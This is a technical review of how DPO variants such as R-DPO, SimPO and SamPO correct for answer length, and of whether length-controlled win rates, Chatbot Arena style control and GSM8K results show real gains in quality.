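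The penalized model won 50.3% of the raw comparisons against 57.6% for the unpenalized one, but it led by 50.5% to 45.5% once the regression controlled for length. (The text of the paper gives the unpenalized model's length-controlled rate as 12%, probably a slip for the 12-point gap between its two win rates.) The penalized model also scored higher on the two benchmarks with no length adjustment, with 7.02 against 6.41 on MT-Bench and 20.7% against 18.1% on Arena-Hard, which suggests that the reversal was not only an effect of the adjustment. The unpenalized model's answers were nearly three times as long as GPT-4's, and the extra text evidently made them worse. However, a single round of plain DPO won 22.1% on Arena-Hard, more than either the penalized or the unpenalized model after three rounds, and accuracy on school mathematics fell over the rounds even with the penalty.

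SamPO is the one correction here that raised both win rates while shortening the answers. On Llama3-8B Instruct, the raw rate rose from 23.3 to 29.0 with answers 11% shorter. Lu and colleagues gave every method nearly the same settings, and SamPO's nine-point lead was over a DPO baseline that hardly improved on the starting model, which had a length-controlled rate of 22.9. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, SamPO beat DPO in all six settings, by 0.6 to 2.1 points.

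Results on the older datasets are mixed. Lu and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on the dialogues and had GPT-4 compare its answers with the SFT model's. SamPO won 82.8% with answers of 113 tokens, and DPO won 74.5% with 250. But DPO combined with ordinary supervised training on the chosen answers did better than either, winning 86.1% with 41 tokens, although it doesn't target length. On the summaries, SamPO won more often than DPO, 65.7% against 61.0%, and wrote longer ones. When the reference model was updated during training, both methods won 73.6%, but SamPO's summaries averaged 50 tokens and DPO's averaged 67.

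Lu and colleagues also applied DPO and SamPO to a much larger model, built on Qwen1.5-72B, using about 480,000 preference pairs. They hired 30 annotators to mark answers as acceptable or incorrect, with between 500 and 1,000 difficult prompts in each of three areas. Averaged over reading comprehension, logical reasoning and role-play, the SFT model scored 70.0%, DPO 72.0% and SamPO 78.2%. In role-play, DPO scored below the SFT model, 57.4% against 59.1%, while SamPO scored 63.6%. Because the annotators marked each answer as acceptable or incorrect instead of choosing the better of two, a preference for longer answers should have affected the results less than it does when GPT-4 is the judge.

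## The view that the corrections mainly shorten answers

For sceptics, R-DPO is the clearest test because it only adds a fixed penalty per token to DPO's loss. SimPO changes more than how length is treated, so its lead over DPO is weaker evidence that correcting for length improves answers. If a preference for length keeps DPO from learning what else makes an answer good, R-DPO's penalty alone should produce better answers.

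### Adding a length penalty to tuned DPO

Meng and colleagues tuned R-DPO and DPO separately in each of the four settings where they tested SimPO. The table gives R-DPO's win rates, with the difference from DPO's in brackets.

| Setting | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 17.4 (+2.3) | 12.8 (+0.3) | 8.0 (−2.4) |
| Mistral-Instruct | 27.3 (+0.5) | 24.5 (−0.4) | 16.1 (−0.2) |
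| Llama-3-Base | 17.6 (−0.6) | 14.4 (−1.1) | 17.2 (+1.3) |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 41.1 (+0.8) | 37.8 (−0.1) | 33.1 (+0.5) |

Averaged over the settings, R-DPO scored 0.75 points higher than DPO on the length-controlled win rate, 0.3 lower on the raw win rate and 0.2 lower on Arena-Hard. Its MT-Bench scores were all within 0.2 of DPO's. We would expect roughly this pattern if the penalty only shortened answers, but differences this small could also be chance. The largest gain and the largest loss were both in Mistral-Base, and each is only about 1.3 standard errors if the two models' results are treated as independent. The loss was on Arena-Hard, which Meng and colleagues suspect of favouring long answers because a method whose answers were 50% longer than SimPO's sometimes beat SimPO there. They conclude that many DPO variants have no advantage over standard DPO.

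They tried four values of $\alpha$ for R-DPO on top of the three values of $\beta$ they tried for DPO, so R-DPO had more chances to score well by luck. But their smallest $\alpha$ was 0.05, while Park and colleagues had used 0.005 and 0.01 on the dialogues. On a pair whose chosen answer is 100 tokens longer, an $\alpha$ of 0.05 adds 5 to the logit, and the pair's gradient weight at the start of training falls from 0.5 to below 0.01. The comparison is therefore evidence that a harsh penalty helps little, and a gentler one might have done better on the same data.

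Length normalization doesn't guarantee a gain either. RRHF, an older method in the same comparison, also scores answers by their average log-probability per token, and adds supervised training on the chosen answer. Its length-controlled win rate was 1.5 to 9 points below DPO's in all four settings. RRHF has no reference model and stops pushing two answers apart once the chosen one scores higher, which may explain its lower win rates.

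In their abstract, Park and colleagues make the fairly modest claim that the penalty prevents length exploitation "while still maintaining improvements in model quality". Sceptics can read the paper's roughly unchanged win rates at equal $\beta$ as a sign that DPO had already learned whatever the judge rewards besides length, and that the penalty only removed some text. Park and colleagues call the same results promising, because GPT-4 favours long answers.

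### Penalties over several rounds

A length penalty should have more to correct when DPO runs for several rounds, because each round trains on answers that the previous round already lengthened. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025) tested two penalties in this setting in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*. They first trained a supervised fine-tuned Mistral 7B model with DPO on 10,000 UltraFeedback pairs. In each of four further rounds, the model wrote two answers to each of 5,000 new prompts, a separate ranking model picked the better one, and DPO trained on the resulting pairs.

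One penalty subtracts an amount proportional to length from the ranking model's score before that model picks the chosen answer, and the other is R-DPO's loss. Kim and colleagues compared both with their own method, preference feature preservation (PFP), which has no length term. PFP uses GPT-4o to infer which features, such as format or depth, made raters prefer each chosen answer. It then adds such features to the model's instructions in the same proportions as in the original data. PFP builds on SPA, in which the model ranks its own answers by implicit reward.

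| Method | Length-controlled win rate | Average length (characters) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, before the four rounds | 9.93 | 1,409 | 6.34 |
| Iterative DPO | 13.13 | 1,709 | 6.53 |
| Iterative DPO, penalty in the ranking | 12.19 | 1,689 | 6.60 |
| Iterative DPO, R-DPO loss | 13.07 | 1,613 | 6.80 |
| SPA | 14.23 | 2,412 | 6.56 |
| PFP | 15.24 | 1,187 | 6.88 |

Neither penalty raised the length-controlled win rate. The differences are within the variation between runs, which was 1.7 points across three runs of SPA and 1.0 across three runs of PFP. R-DPO raised the MT-Bench score by 0.27, but that test has only 80 questions.

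The penalties barely shortened the answers either, by 1% and 6%, so this experiment can't show what shortening does to quality. Stronger penalties didn't shorten answers more. After one round, R-DPO gave answers of 1,385 characters at 0.01 and 1,519 at 0.1, compared with 1,418 without a penalty. Kim and colleagues conclude that heuristic length control is often unstable, but the problem may be how they applied it. The R-DPO loss printed in their appendix has the length term outside the sigmoid, where it couldn't affect training because it doesn't depend on the model's parameters, though this may only be a misprint. Liu, Zhou and colleagues, who also ran R-DPO's penalty over several rounds, ended with answers less than half as long as those of the unpenalized model.

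PFP's result is more useful to the sceptics. Its answers were half as long as SPA's, and over three runs its length-controlled win rate averaged 14.6 against SPA's 13.2. This suggests that answers can grow longer because the model drifts toward whichever features win most often, and that correcting the drift does more than penalising length. But PFP also trained on GPT-4o's guesses about the raters' reasons, which the length penalties did not use. And it started from a DPO model that already wrote shorter answers (1,135 characters), so the four rounds lengthened its answers by only 5%.

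### How much of the taste for length is bias?

A penalty that worked perfectly would still need a strength, and the preference data can't supply it. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, prove this for a version of DPO that gives each annotator a bias parameter. In their model, annotator $k$ responds to an answer's quality $r$ plus a personal bonus $\theta_k$ for some attribute, such as being long. With $\delta = 1$ for a long answer and $\delta = 0$ for a short one, the chance that annotator $k$ prefers $y_1$ is

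$$p_k(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) + \theta_k(\delta_1 - \delta_2)\big)$$

If we add a constant $c$ to the reward of every long answer and subtract $c$ from every annotator's bias, the predicted probability of every vote stays the same. When $y_1$ is long and $y_2$ is short, the gap in reward rises by $c$ and the bias term falls by $c$, so their sum doesn't change. When both answers are long, or neither is, both terms stay the same. We therefore can't determine $c$ from the votes, however many we collect.

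Their theorem also shows that the votes determine the difference between any two annotators' biases if chains of links connect all the annotators. Two annotators are linked if both judged the same pair and only one of its answers was long. The votes then leave undetermined only the common level of the biases and any reward shift that is equal for both answers in a pair, which plain DPO can't detect either.

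Suppose three annotators compare answers that differ only in length, and choose the longer one 77%, 69% and 60% of the time. The extra length may be worth nothing to a reader, with the annotators biased towards it by 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4. Or it may be worth 0.8, with biases of 0.4, 0 and −0.4, so that the third annotator is unfairly harsh on long answers. Both accounts predict the same votes, but they lead to very different models. Ferrara and colleagues show that moving $c$ from the biases into the reward multiplies the model's odds of giving the long version over the short one by $e^{c/\beta}$, which is about 3,000 when $c = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.1$. Real training wouldn't produce a difference that large, but the calculation shows how much the model can depend on a choice that the votes don't settle.

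R-DPO has the same problem. Its extra term has the same form, with the number of tokens in place of $\delta$ and a single shared bias $\alpha$, so for any $\alpha$, some reward fits the votes equally well. Park and colleagues derive $\alpha$ as a penalty that the developer puts on length, while in Ferrara and colleagues' account it would be an estimate of the raters' bias. The loss is the same either way, so a developer who uses it could be removing a bias or overriding a sound preference.

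The theorem concerns rewards that can take any value, and a real language model is less flexible. Training does reach a particular solution, which Ferrara and colleagues attribute to the dynamics of optimization. They start with the reference model and set all biases to zero. The bias parameters have their own learning rate and absorb most of the shared preference before the language model does. On votes from real annotators, this removed about half of the length that DPO added. The result depends on the starting point, so it isn't evidence of how much length benefits readers. To measure that, a developer would need more than the votes, such as judgments from people already known to be unbiased, and it's unclear how to identify such people when the attribute is length.

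### One penalty, two prompts

Suppose a rater compares a 150-token answer with a 250-token answer to each of two questions and chooses the longer one both times. The first question is how to jump-start a car. The shorter answer stops when the engine starts, and the longer one also explains the order in which to remove the cables. The second question is why the sky is blue. The longer answer gives the same explanation as the shorter one, then repeats it in other words.

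R-DPO with $\alpha = 0.02$ adds 2 to the logit of each pair, so both gradient weights fall from 0.5 to 0.12 at the start of training. The pair that teaches a necessary safety step and the repetitive pair each lose three quarters of their influence. LD-DPO discounts the last 100 tokens of both long answers, which are the cable instructions in one and the repetition in the other. SamPO leaves out 100 of the 250 tokens at random, including on average 40% of the cable instructions. Length normalization divides the sums for both long answers by 250. All of these corrections depend on the number or position of tokens, not on what the extra tokens contribute.

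Defenders can reply that treating two pairs equally doesn't lead to equal results, because raters vote differently on them. Suppose that across many pairs of each kind, 88% of votes go to the longer answer when it adds a needed step and 62% when it only repeats itself. If the model can fit each kind of pair exactly, DPO gives the longer answer a lead in implicit reward equal to the logit of its vote share, which is 2.0 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. R-DPO subtracts $100\alpha$ from both leads.

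| $\alpha$ | Lead of the longer answer, needed step | Lead of the longer answer, repetition |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain DPO) | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| 0.02 | 0 | −1.5 |
| 0.03 | −1.0 | −2.5 |

At $\alpha = 0.01$ training favours the long answer about the car and the short answer about the sky, as a careful editor would. A length penalty therefore still allows long answers when raters prefer them strongly enough. But all four rows fit the votes equally well. The votes show that raters want the extra text more in one case than in the other, and the developer decides which extra text is worth having by choosing $\alpha$. If raters liked repetition as much as the missing step, no value of $\alpha$ could separate the two.

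Since someone has to choose, defenders can argue for choosing openly. A developer can state a target length and adjust $\alpha$ until the model's answers meet it, and anyone can then measure whether they do. Ferrara and colleagues work this out for attributes with an obviously fair rate. If answers end with a signature, and half of the names should be women's, the reward needs a shift of

$$c = \beta\left[\log\frac{t}{1-t} - \log\frac{p}{1-p}\right]$$

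where $t$ is the target rate and $p$ the reference model's rate. At $\beta = 0.1$, a reference model that uses a woman's name 46.5% of the time needs a shift of only 0.014 to reach one half.

They think this approach fails for length, which has no fair value because a longer answer is sometimes better. For length they would keep the reference model's habits as the standard, although they also call the rate at which it shows any attribute an accident of pretraining. A developer could set different targets for different uses, such as short replies in customer service and longer ones in tutoring. Stating the targets would make the choice visible, but it wouldn't show that the shorter answers are better.

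Evaluation has the same problem, because a judge comparing two models' answers is in effect another annotator with an unknown bias. We can't tell from its verdicts alone how much of its preference for long answers is a mistake.

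## Whether length-controlled win rates measure quality

A judge's verdict reflects both its view of two answers and its preference for longer ones. The length-controlled win rate uses a regression to separate the two afterwards. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* because developers could raise a model's AlpacaEval ranking by making its answers longer. AlpacaEval 2 compares every model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, which is also the judge. For each question, the judge gives a probability that the model's answer is better, and the raw win rate is the average of these probabilities.

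### The regression

Dubois and colleagues predict the judge's preference from three things: which model is competing, how long its answer is, and how hard the question is. With a fixed baseline, the prediction for model $m$ on question $x$ is

$$q_m(x) = \sigma\Big(a_m + b_m \tanh\Big(\frac{\mathrm{len}(y_m) - \mathrm{len}(y_0)}{s_m}\Big) + c_m d_x\Big)$$

where $y_m$ is the model's answer, $y_0$ is the baseline's, and $\sigma$ is the same logistic function as in the DPO loss.

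The number $a_m$ is the model's general strength against the baseline. The middle term, for length, divides the difference in length by its standard deviation, $s_m$, and passes the result through a tanh. Because the tanh flattens out, the first few hundred extra characters count for more than the next few hundred. The coefficient $b_m$ sets how much length matters for this model. In the last term, $d_x$ is the difficulty of the question for the baseline, and $c_m$ sets how strongly that difficulty affects model $m$'s chances. Dubois and colleagues estimate $d_x$ once, from all the models on the leaderboard, and then fit $a_m$, $b_m$ and $c_m$ for each model separately, so adding a new model doesn't change the scores of the old ones.

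To get the length-controlled win rate, they delete the length term and average what is left:

$$\mathrm{LC}_m = 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma(a_m + c_m d_x)\big]$$

The length-controlled score still has the basic properties of a win rate. The baseline scores 50 against itself, and if model A scores 60 against model B, then B scores 40 against A.

Suppose a model's answers are shorter than the baseline's, its length term is −0.3, and its remaining terms add up to 0.2 on every question. Its raw win rate is $\sigma(-0.1)$, or 47.5%, and its length-controlled win rate is $\sigma(0.2)$, or 55%. Now suppose a second model's answers are exactly as long as the baseline's and its remaining terms add up to 0.1. It scores 52.5% on both measures. The first model wins fewer comparisons than the second but gets a higher length-controlled score.

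Something similar happens on the real leaderboard. Meng and colleagues report raw win rates of 29.1% for Claude 3 Opus and 37.9% for their DPO-trained Llama 3 8B. Opus's answers are about a quarter shorter, and after length control Opus scores 40.5% and the Llama model 40.3%.

### What the length term contains

The adjusted score of 55% is the better guide to quality if the first model in the example lost points only because the judge is biased against short answers. If it lost points because its short answers left things out, the raw score of 47.5% is better, because removing the length term hides a real fault.

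Most cases probably lie in between. Let $s$ be the share of the length term that reflects missing content. The first model's real lead over the baseline is then $0.2 - 0.3s$, so it is better than the second model, whose lead is 0.1, only if $s$ is below one third. The regression can't determine $s$, because padding and content produce the same $b_m$. Ferrara and colleagues proved that the same ambiguity exists in annotators' votes. Dubois and colleagues resolve it by assuming that any effect a model has on the judge's preference through length is undesirable. Among the limitations they list is that their method supposes one would want to compare answers as if they were equally long.

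Fitting $b_m$ separately for each model creates another problem. The estimate depends on whether the model does better on questions where its answer is longer relative to the baseline's. But a model may write shorter answers where its knowledge is weakest. The regression would then attribute some of the effect of weak knowledge to length, and deleting the length term would leave that part out of the corrected win rate.

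Dubois and colleagues showed how far this can go by cutting GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, except for those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate of the resulting set was 3.7%. Because the short answers lost and the long ones won, the regression attributed the losses to length and gave a length-controlled rate of 25.9%. A weak penalty on the size of $b_m$, which they built into the final metric, reduced that to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate. They report that the penalty has no perceptible effect on ordinary models. A length-corrected DPO model that became brief mainly where it was weak would get a milder version of the same benefit, even if nobody intended it.

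### Agreement with users, and the effect of a request for brevity

The main evidence that length-controlled win rates measure quality is their agreement with Chatbot Arena. Across 38 models, length control raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and the Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, which corresponds to a typical disagreement of about two places instead of four. The improvement is not quite significant by the usual standard (p = 0.07). Many open preference-trained models fell on the leaderboard. One Mistral model trained with DPO, whose answers were about 28% longer than GPT-4 Turbo's, dropped eight places, while the June 2023 version of GPT-4 rose twenty.

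A correlation over 38 models from many developers mostly reflects large differences in ability. The disputes over DPO variants concern two versions of one model that differ by two to six points, and a metric can rank the 38 models well but still rank two such versions in the wrong order.

The tests with altered prompts are more relevant to the dispute. Dubois and colleagues asked six models to be as concise as possible while still including the necessary information, or to give as much detail as possible, and compared the scores with those for the ordinary prompt.

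| Model | Concise, raw | Concise, length-controlled | Ordinary, raw | Ordinary, length-controlled | Detailed, raw | Detailed, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |
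| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 | 15.8 | 9.2 | 19.3 | 12.8 | 22.0 |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0 | 4.5 | 2.6 | 5.9 | 2.9 | 6.8 |

Length control makes the scores much steadier across the three prompts, reducing the spread from 25% to 10% of the average score. The spread is still large for some models, at 12 points each for Claude 2.1 and the older GPT-4.

Asking for brevity lowered the length-controlled win rate of all six models, though only slightly for Mixtral. This suggests that shortening answers doesn't raise the score by itself, so a DPO variant that shortens answers and raises the score does something that a request for brevity did not do for these models. The comparison would be cleaner with a model that DPO had already made verbose, since asking it to be brief might remove mostly filler.

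Later measurements also show that the length-controlled win rate changes with answer length. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), a single model's rate ranged from 23% to 29% when only the requested length changed. That six-point range is as large as most of the gains that the DPO variants report over DPO. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo answer the AlpacaEval questions within five word ranges and compared the results with its own ordinary answers. Its length-controlled rate rose from 43.8% at an average of 146 words to 54.3% at 708 words, then fell to 36.2% at 913. Part of this variation could reflect real differences in quality, since a 146-word answer may well omit something useful.

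### Padded answers

An experimenter can separate padding from content by lengthening an answer without improving it and asking people and models which version they prefer. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They had GPT-4o answer 100 one-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena, told it to lengthen each answer without changing anything else, and then had it shorten the longer version. They compared the two rewritten versions so that any quirks of rewriting would affect both. Three paid raters judged each pair.

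People preferred the lengthened answer 33.7% of the time, while four open reward models preferred it 60.1% of the time on average. In the same experiment, three language models acting as judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) differed most from people on length and vagueness. A vague answer makes many broad claims instead of a few specific ones.

This is good evidence that win rates that don't correct for length inflate the scores of wordy models, but it has some weak points. The raters were unanimous on only about one in six of the pairs that had a clear majority, so people preferred the shorter version on average, but only weakly in any one case. The sample rewrite that Bharadwaj and colleagues print, on the benefits of exercise, adds details such as a recommended duration, so the long versions weren't pure padding. And one-sentence questions may need less text than the tasks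 for which people most want a long answer.

Reformatting gave a different result. When GPT-4o restructured answers, typically into lists, the reward models chose the structured version 89.5% of the time, and people chose it about as often. A judge's preference for lists may therefore be a poor example of machine bias, at least on short questions where a list does little harm.

Hu and colleagues found that cruder padding doesn't work on GPT-4 Turbo. An answer pasted three times in a row lost more often than a single copy, and answers filled with broad, unrelated detail lost too. Answers written to a request for thorough coverage won. In a further test, all ten reward models scored thorough answers above ordinary ones and ordinary ones above concise ones, and human raters agreed with this order. Judges evidently reward extra information, but they also reward fluent elaboration that people find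 unnecessary. On a question about whether a tweet was offensive, GPT-4 Turbo preferred an answer of several hundred words, while people preferred the short one.

### Length-controlled scores against human ratings

Hu and colleagues also checked the metric directly against human judgments. They recruited 25 researchers and professionals who work with language models, and had five of them compare each answer with a reference answer. The answers came from three models under three prompts. One prompt asked for concise answers, another for detailed ones, and the third, which they call the quality prompt, for answers that were detailed, relevant and logical.

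The first run of the comparison used GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary answer as the reference, as in AlpacaEval. For the second run, called AdapAlpaca, GPT-4 Turbo wrote references in five length ranges (up to 200 words, 200 to 400, and so on up to 1,000), and each answer was compared with a reference from its own range. The table shows the share of comparisons that each answer won.

| Model and prompt | People, ordinary reference | Judge, raw | Judge, length-controlled | People, reference of similar length |
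|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 | 29.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 | 56.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, quality | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 | 58.9 |
| Llama 3 70B, concise | 5.7 | 11.1 | 25.7 | 7.2 |
| Llama 3 70B, detailed | 46.1 | 50.8 | 38.6 | 42.0 |
| Llama 3 70B, quality | 53.5 | 56.5 | 42.6 | 51.6 |
| Qwen1.5 72B, concise | 9.2 | 13.2 | 31.0 | 8.6 |
| Qwen1.5 72B, detailed | 45.5 | 42.7 | 38.5 | 40.0 |
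| Qwen1.5 72B, quality | 46.6 | 48.9 | 40.6 | 43.2 |

Hu and colleagues compare the judge's scores with the first column. The length-controlled rate differs from it by 6 to 24 points and the raw rate by 2 to 5, and they conclude that length control gives a wrong estimate of what people prefer. The comparison is unfair because the length-controlled rate is meant to predict preferences between answers of equal length, while the answers in the first column could differ in length. If people prefer longer answers, for good reasons or bad, their preferences will differ from a score that removes the effect of length.

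The last column is the proper target, and the metric does better there, though still not well. On average, the length-controlled rate misses it by 8.3 points and the raw rate by 7.3. For the detailed and quality prompts, the raw rate is always too high, by 3 to 11 points, as expected from a judge that favours long answers, while the length-controlled rate is always too low, by 1 to 10 points. For the concise prompt, the length-controlled rate is too high by 6, 18 and 22 points. The regression therefore seems to overcorrect in favour of short answers, which would inflate the score of a DPO variant that only shortens them.

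The overcorrection is probably smaller for the DPO variants than for these prompts. The references in the lowest length range averaged 146 words, so a 40-word answer was still compared with a much longer one. The last column therefore understates how good the concise answers were for their length. The variants also shorten answers much less than a request for concision does. Most of the LD-DPO and SamPO models wrote answers 8 to 30% shorter than DPO's.

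The quality prompt gives stronger evidence that the regression removes some quality along with length. People preferred GPT-4 Turbo's answers under that prompt to references of similar length, by 58.9 to 41.1, yet the answers' length-controlled win rate was 49.4, which would make them no better than the model's ordinary answers.

Matching lengths directly avoids the regression, and Hu and colleagues used this method to compare the Tulu 2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters before and after DPO, with GPT-4 Turbo as judge. DPO had lengthened the answers by about 40%. It raised the win rate by 4.7, 6.5 and 8.3 points against ordinary references, and by 3.2, 5.1 and 7.0 points against references of similar length. Between two thirds and five sixths of plain DPO's gain remained, which limits how much of its apparent improvement could be due to length, at least for models whose answers hadn't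 become drastically longer. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a comparable result for preference training with a separate reward model. Chen and colleagues (2024) gave a reward model one output that tracks length and another that is uncorrelated with it, and models trained on the second output did better at matched length.

### Votes on Chatbot Arena

Human votes don't depend on the regression or the judge, though they have biases too. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji asked crowd workers, experts and language models to judge deliberately flawed answers, and found that answers with factual errors were rated higher than ones that were too short or had grammatical errors.

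The most cited human result for the DPO variants is Gemma-2-9B-it's eleven-place rise on Chatbot Arena after SimPO training. The model's automatic scores rose much more. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 went from 51.1% to 72.4%, and its raw win rate from 38.1% to 65.9%. That put the 9-billion-parameter model 17 points above the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo with length control and 20 points above it without. The two models' answers were almost equally long (1,833 and 1,802 characters), so length can't explain that lead.

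Users preferred the model to its predecessor, which supports the claim of a real improvement. Its AlpacaEval score would suggest that it was the best model in the field, but users did not rate it that highly. The judge, GPT-4 Turbo, apparently rewarded something in its answers that users valued less, and a regression on length cannot remove that effect. Meng and colleagues also used a separate reward model to choose the training pairs. If that model favors the same qualities as the judge, the training would raise the judge's scores faster than people's.

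LMSYS, the group that ran Chatbot Arena, introduced style control in *Does style matter?* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, 2024) on 28 August 2024, about three weeks before the date of SimPO's ranking. The method estimates how much style contributes to a rank by adding four features of the competing answers to the Bradley-Terry regression that produces the site's scores: length in tokens, and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. Each feature is the difference between the two answers' counts divided by the sum of those counts, so 520 tokens against 500 gives a length value of 0.02, and 40 against 20 gives 0.33. Unlike AlpacaEval's regression, this one uses a single length coefficient for all models, so a model can't gain by having an unusual pattern of long and short answers.

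After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On the harder prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place. Length mattered much more than the three formatting features, so human votes depend on length too. The SimPO model's answers are 17% longer, which is a difference of only 0.08 on the Arena's scale, so length is unlikely to explain the whole climb. But Meng and colleagues cite a single rank for each model, without style control, so the size of the effect is unknown.

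Style-controlled ranks would not have settled the question either. Li and colleagues note that their analysis is observational and that length may correlate with real quality. In their example, an answer that works through the steps of a reasoning question is both longer and better. LMArena acknowledges the same limit in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, which later extended the analysis to emoji and emotional tone.

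### Comparing answers at a requested length

Specifying a length in the prompt avoids part of this problem. If the user wants 150 words, a 400-word answer is worse in a way anyone can check by counting, so the evaluator doesn't need to guess how much of a judge's preference for length is deserved. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* adds a maximum length to questions from AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench. Many strong models exceeded the limit.

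In *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling* (ICLR 2026), Cai, Zhu and colleagues found that fine-tuned models consistently struggle to follow explicit length instructions, even though length strongly influences what reward models prefer. Their DPO variant, Rc-DPO, trains on an augmented dataset and models which content people prefer separately from whether an answer meets the requested length. It is meant to reduce length bias and make models follow length instructions better, and they report that it works across various models and datasets.

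R-DPO and the normalized losses set one treatment of length during training and apply it to every prompt. Rc-DPO lets the user choose the length, so a gain at a requested length can't come from the model simply having learned to write less everywhere. But most people don't state a length when they ask a question, and a model that follows length instructions perfectly could still pad its answers or cut them too short when the prompt doesn't specify one.

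## What happens to completeness, reasoning and mathematics

A mathematics problem has one right answer, so a model's score doesn't depend on whether a judge prefers long responses. The usual test is GSM8K, a set of about 1,300 school word problems. The model writes out its working, and a program compares the final number with the correct one. A length correction that removes steps of the working along with the padding should lower the score.

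### School mathematics in the SimPO experiments

Meng and colleagues tested every model from their four settings on GSM8K, with five worked examples in each prompt. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Setting | SFT model | DPO | R-DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 28.13 | 21.76 | 18.12 | 22.21 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 40.49 | 40.33 | 37.00 | 35.25 |
| Llama-3-Base | 46.32 | 38.67 | 39.27 | 31.54 |
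| Llama-3-Instruct | 68.69 | 49.81 | 43.90 | 50.72 |
| Average | 45.9 | 37.6 | 34.6 | 34.9 |

The length-corrected models score about 11 points below the SFT model on average, but about three quarters of that drop already occurs with plain DPO, which scores 8.3 points below SFT. R-DPO scores 3.1 points below plain DPO, and SimPO scores 2.7 points below it.

DPO loses between 0.2 points in Mistral-Instruct and 18.9 in Llama-3-Instruct, and the latter is more than half of its total loss across the four settings. R-DPO scores 3.3 to 5.9 points below DPO in three settings and 0.6 above it in Llama-3-Base. SimPO scores slightly above DPO in Mistral-Base and Llama-3-Instruct, and 5.1 and 7.1 points below it in the other two. With 1,300 questions, the gap between two models has a standard error of up to about 1.9 points if we treat their results as independent, so SimPO's two losses to DPO are probably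 real, while its small gains are probably noise.

The damage is mostly limited to GSM8K, the only one of the six fixed-answer tests in these experiments where the model has to write out a solution. The other five are multiple-choice. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the average over the four settings was 63.1 for the SFT models, 62.6 for DPO and 62.3 for SimPO. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model recognises common misconceptions, the average rose from 51.0 for the SFT models to 58.1 with DPO and 59.8 with SimPO.

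### Why the scores fell

These results don't fit well with the explanation most relevant to the dispute over length, that shorter answers leave out reasoning steps. SimPO scored lower than DPO on mathematics in Mistral-Instruct and Llama-3-Base, even though its AlpacaEval 2 answers were 21% and 13% longer. In Llama-3-Instruct, R-DPO scored 5.9 points lower than DPO on GSM8K, though its answers were only 2% shorter. These lengths come from chat questions, and a model might write more in chat while writing less arithmetic, so they don't rule the explanation out.

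Other methods trained on the same data show that answer length and mathematics scores are only weakly connected. ORPO compares the two answers without a reference model and adds ordinary supervised training on the chosen one. KTO uses a reference model but scores good and bad answers separately instead of in pairs. In Mistral-Base, ORPO's chat answers were as long as DPO's, and its GSM8K score was almost twice as high. KTO's chat answers were 23% shorter than DPO's, and its GSM8K score was 17 points higher.

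| Method | Supervised term on the chosen answer | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct | Llama-3-Base | Llama-3-Instruct | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | yes | 42.15 | 36.85 | 50.04 | 64.59 | 48.4 |
| SLiC-HF | yes | 33.74 | 39.65 | 48.82 | 66.57 | 47.2 |
| CPO | yes | 33.06 | 38.74 | 46.93 | 67.40 | 46.5 |
| KTO | no | 38.51 | 38.82 | 38.97 | 57.01 | 43.3 |
| RRHF | yes | 4.78 | 37.76 | 44.28 | 66.11 | 38.2 |
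| IPO | no | 27.14 | 39.42 | 22.67 | 58.23 | 36.9 |

Most methods with a supervised term preserved mathematical performance, which supports an explanation that Meng and colleagues take from Pal and colleagues (2024). DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' log-ratios, so it can improve while both answers become less likely. Suppose training changes the log-probability of the chosen answer by −10 and that of the rejected one by −30. At $\beta = 0.1$ the logit rises from 0 to 2 and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.13, although the chosen answer has become about 22,000 times less likely. Pairs of mathematical solutions are especially vulnerable because a wrong solution may differ from a right one by a single token, such as a 5 in place of a 4, so lowering the wrong solution's probability can also lower the probability of correct working. A supervised term prevents this by raising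 the chosen answer's probability directly.

SimPO has no reference model to keep the likelihood of the chosen answers from falling, and Meng and colleagues found that a larger margin $\gamma$ lowers the average log-likelihood of those answers. They then added a supervised term to SimPO in the Llama-3-Instruct setting, after relabelling the training pairs with a stronger reward model. The GSM8K score fell from 68.69 to 55.65 without the term and to 64.06 with it, so the term recovered almost two thirds of the loss. But the term also lowered the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 53.7 to 41.4, below the 48.2 of plain DPO on the same pairs.

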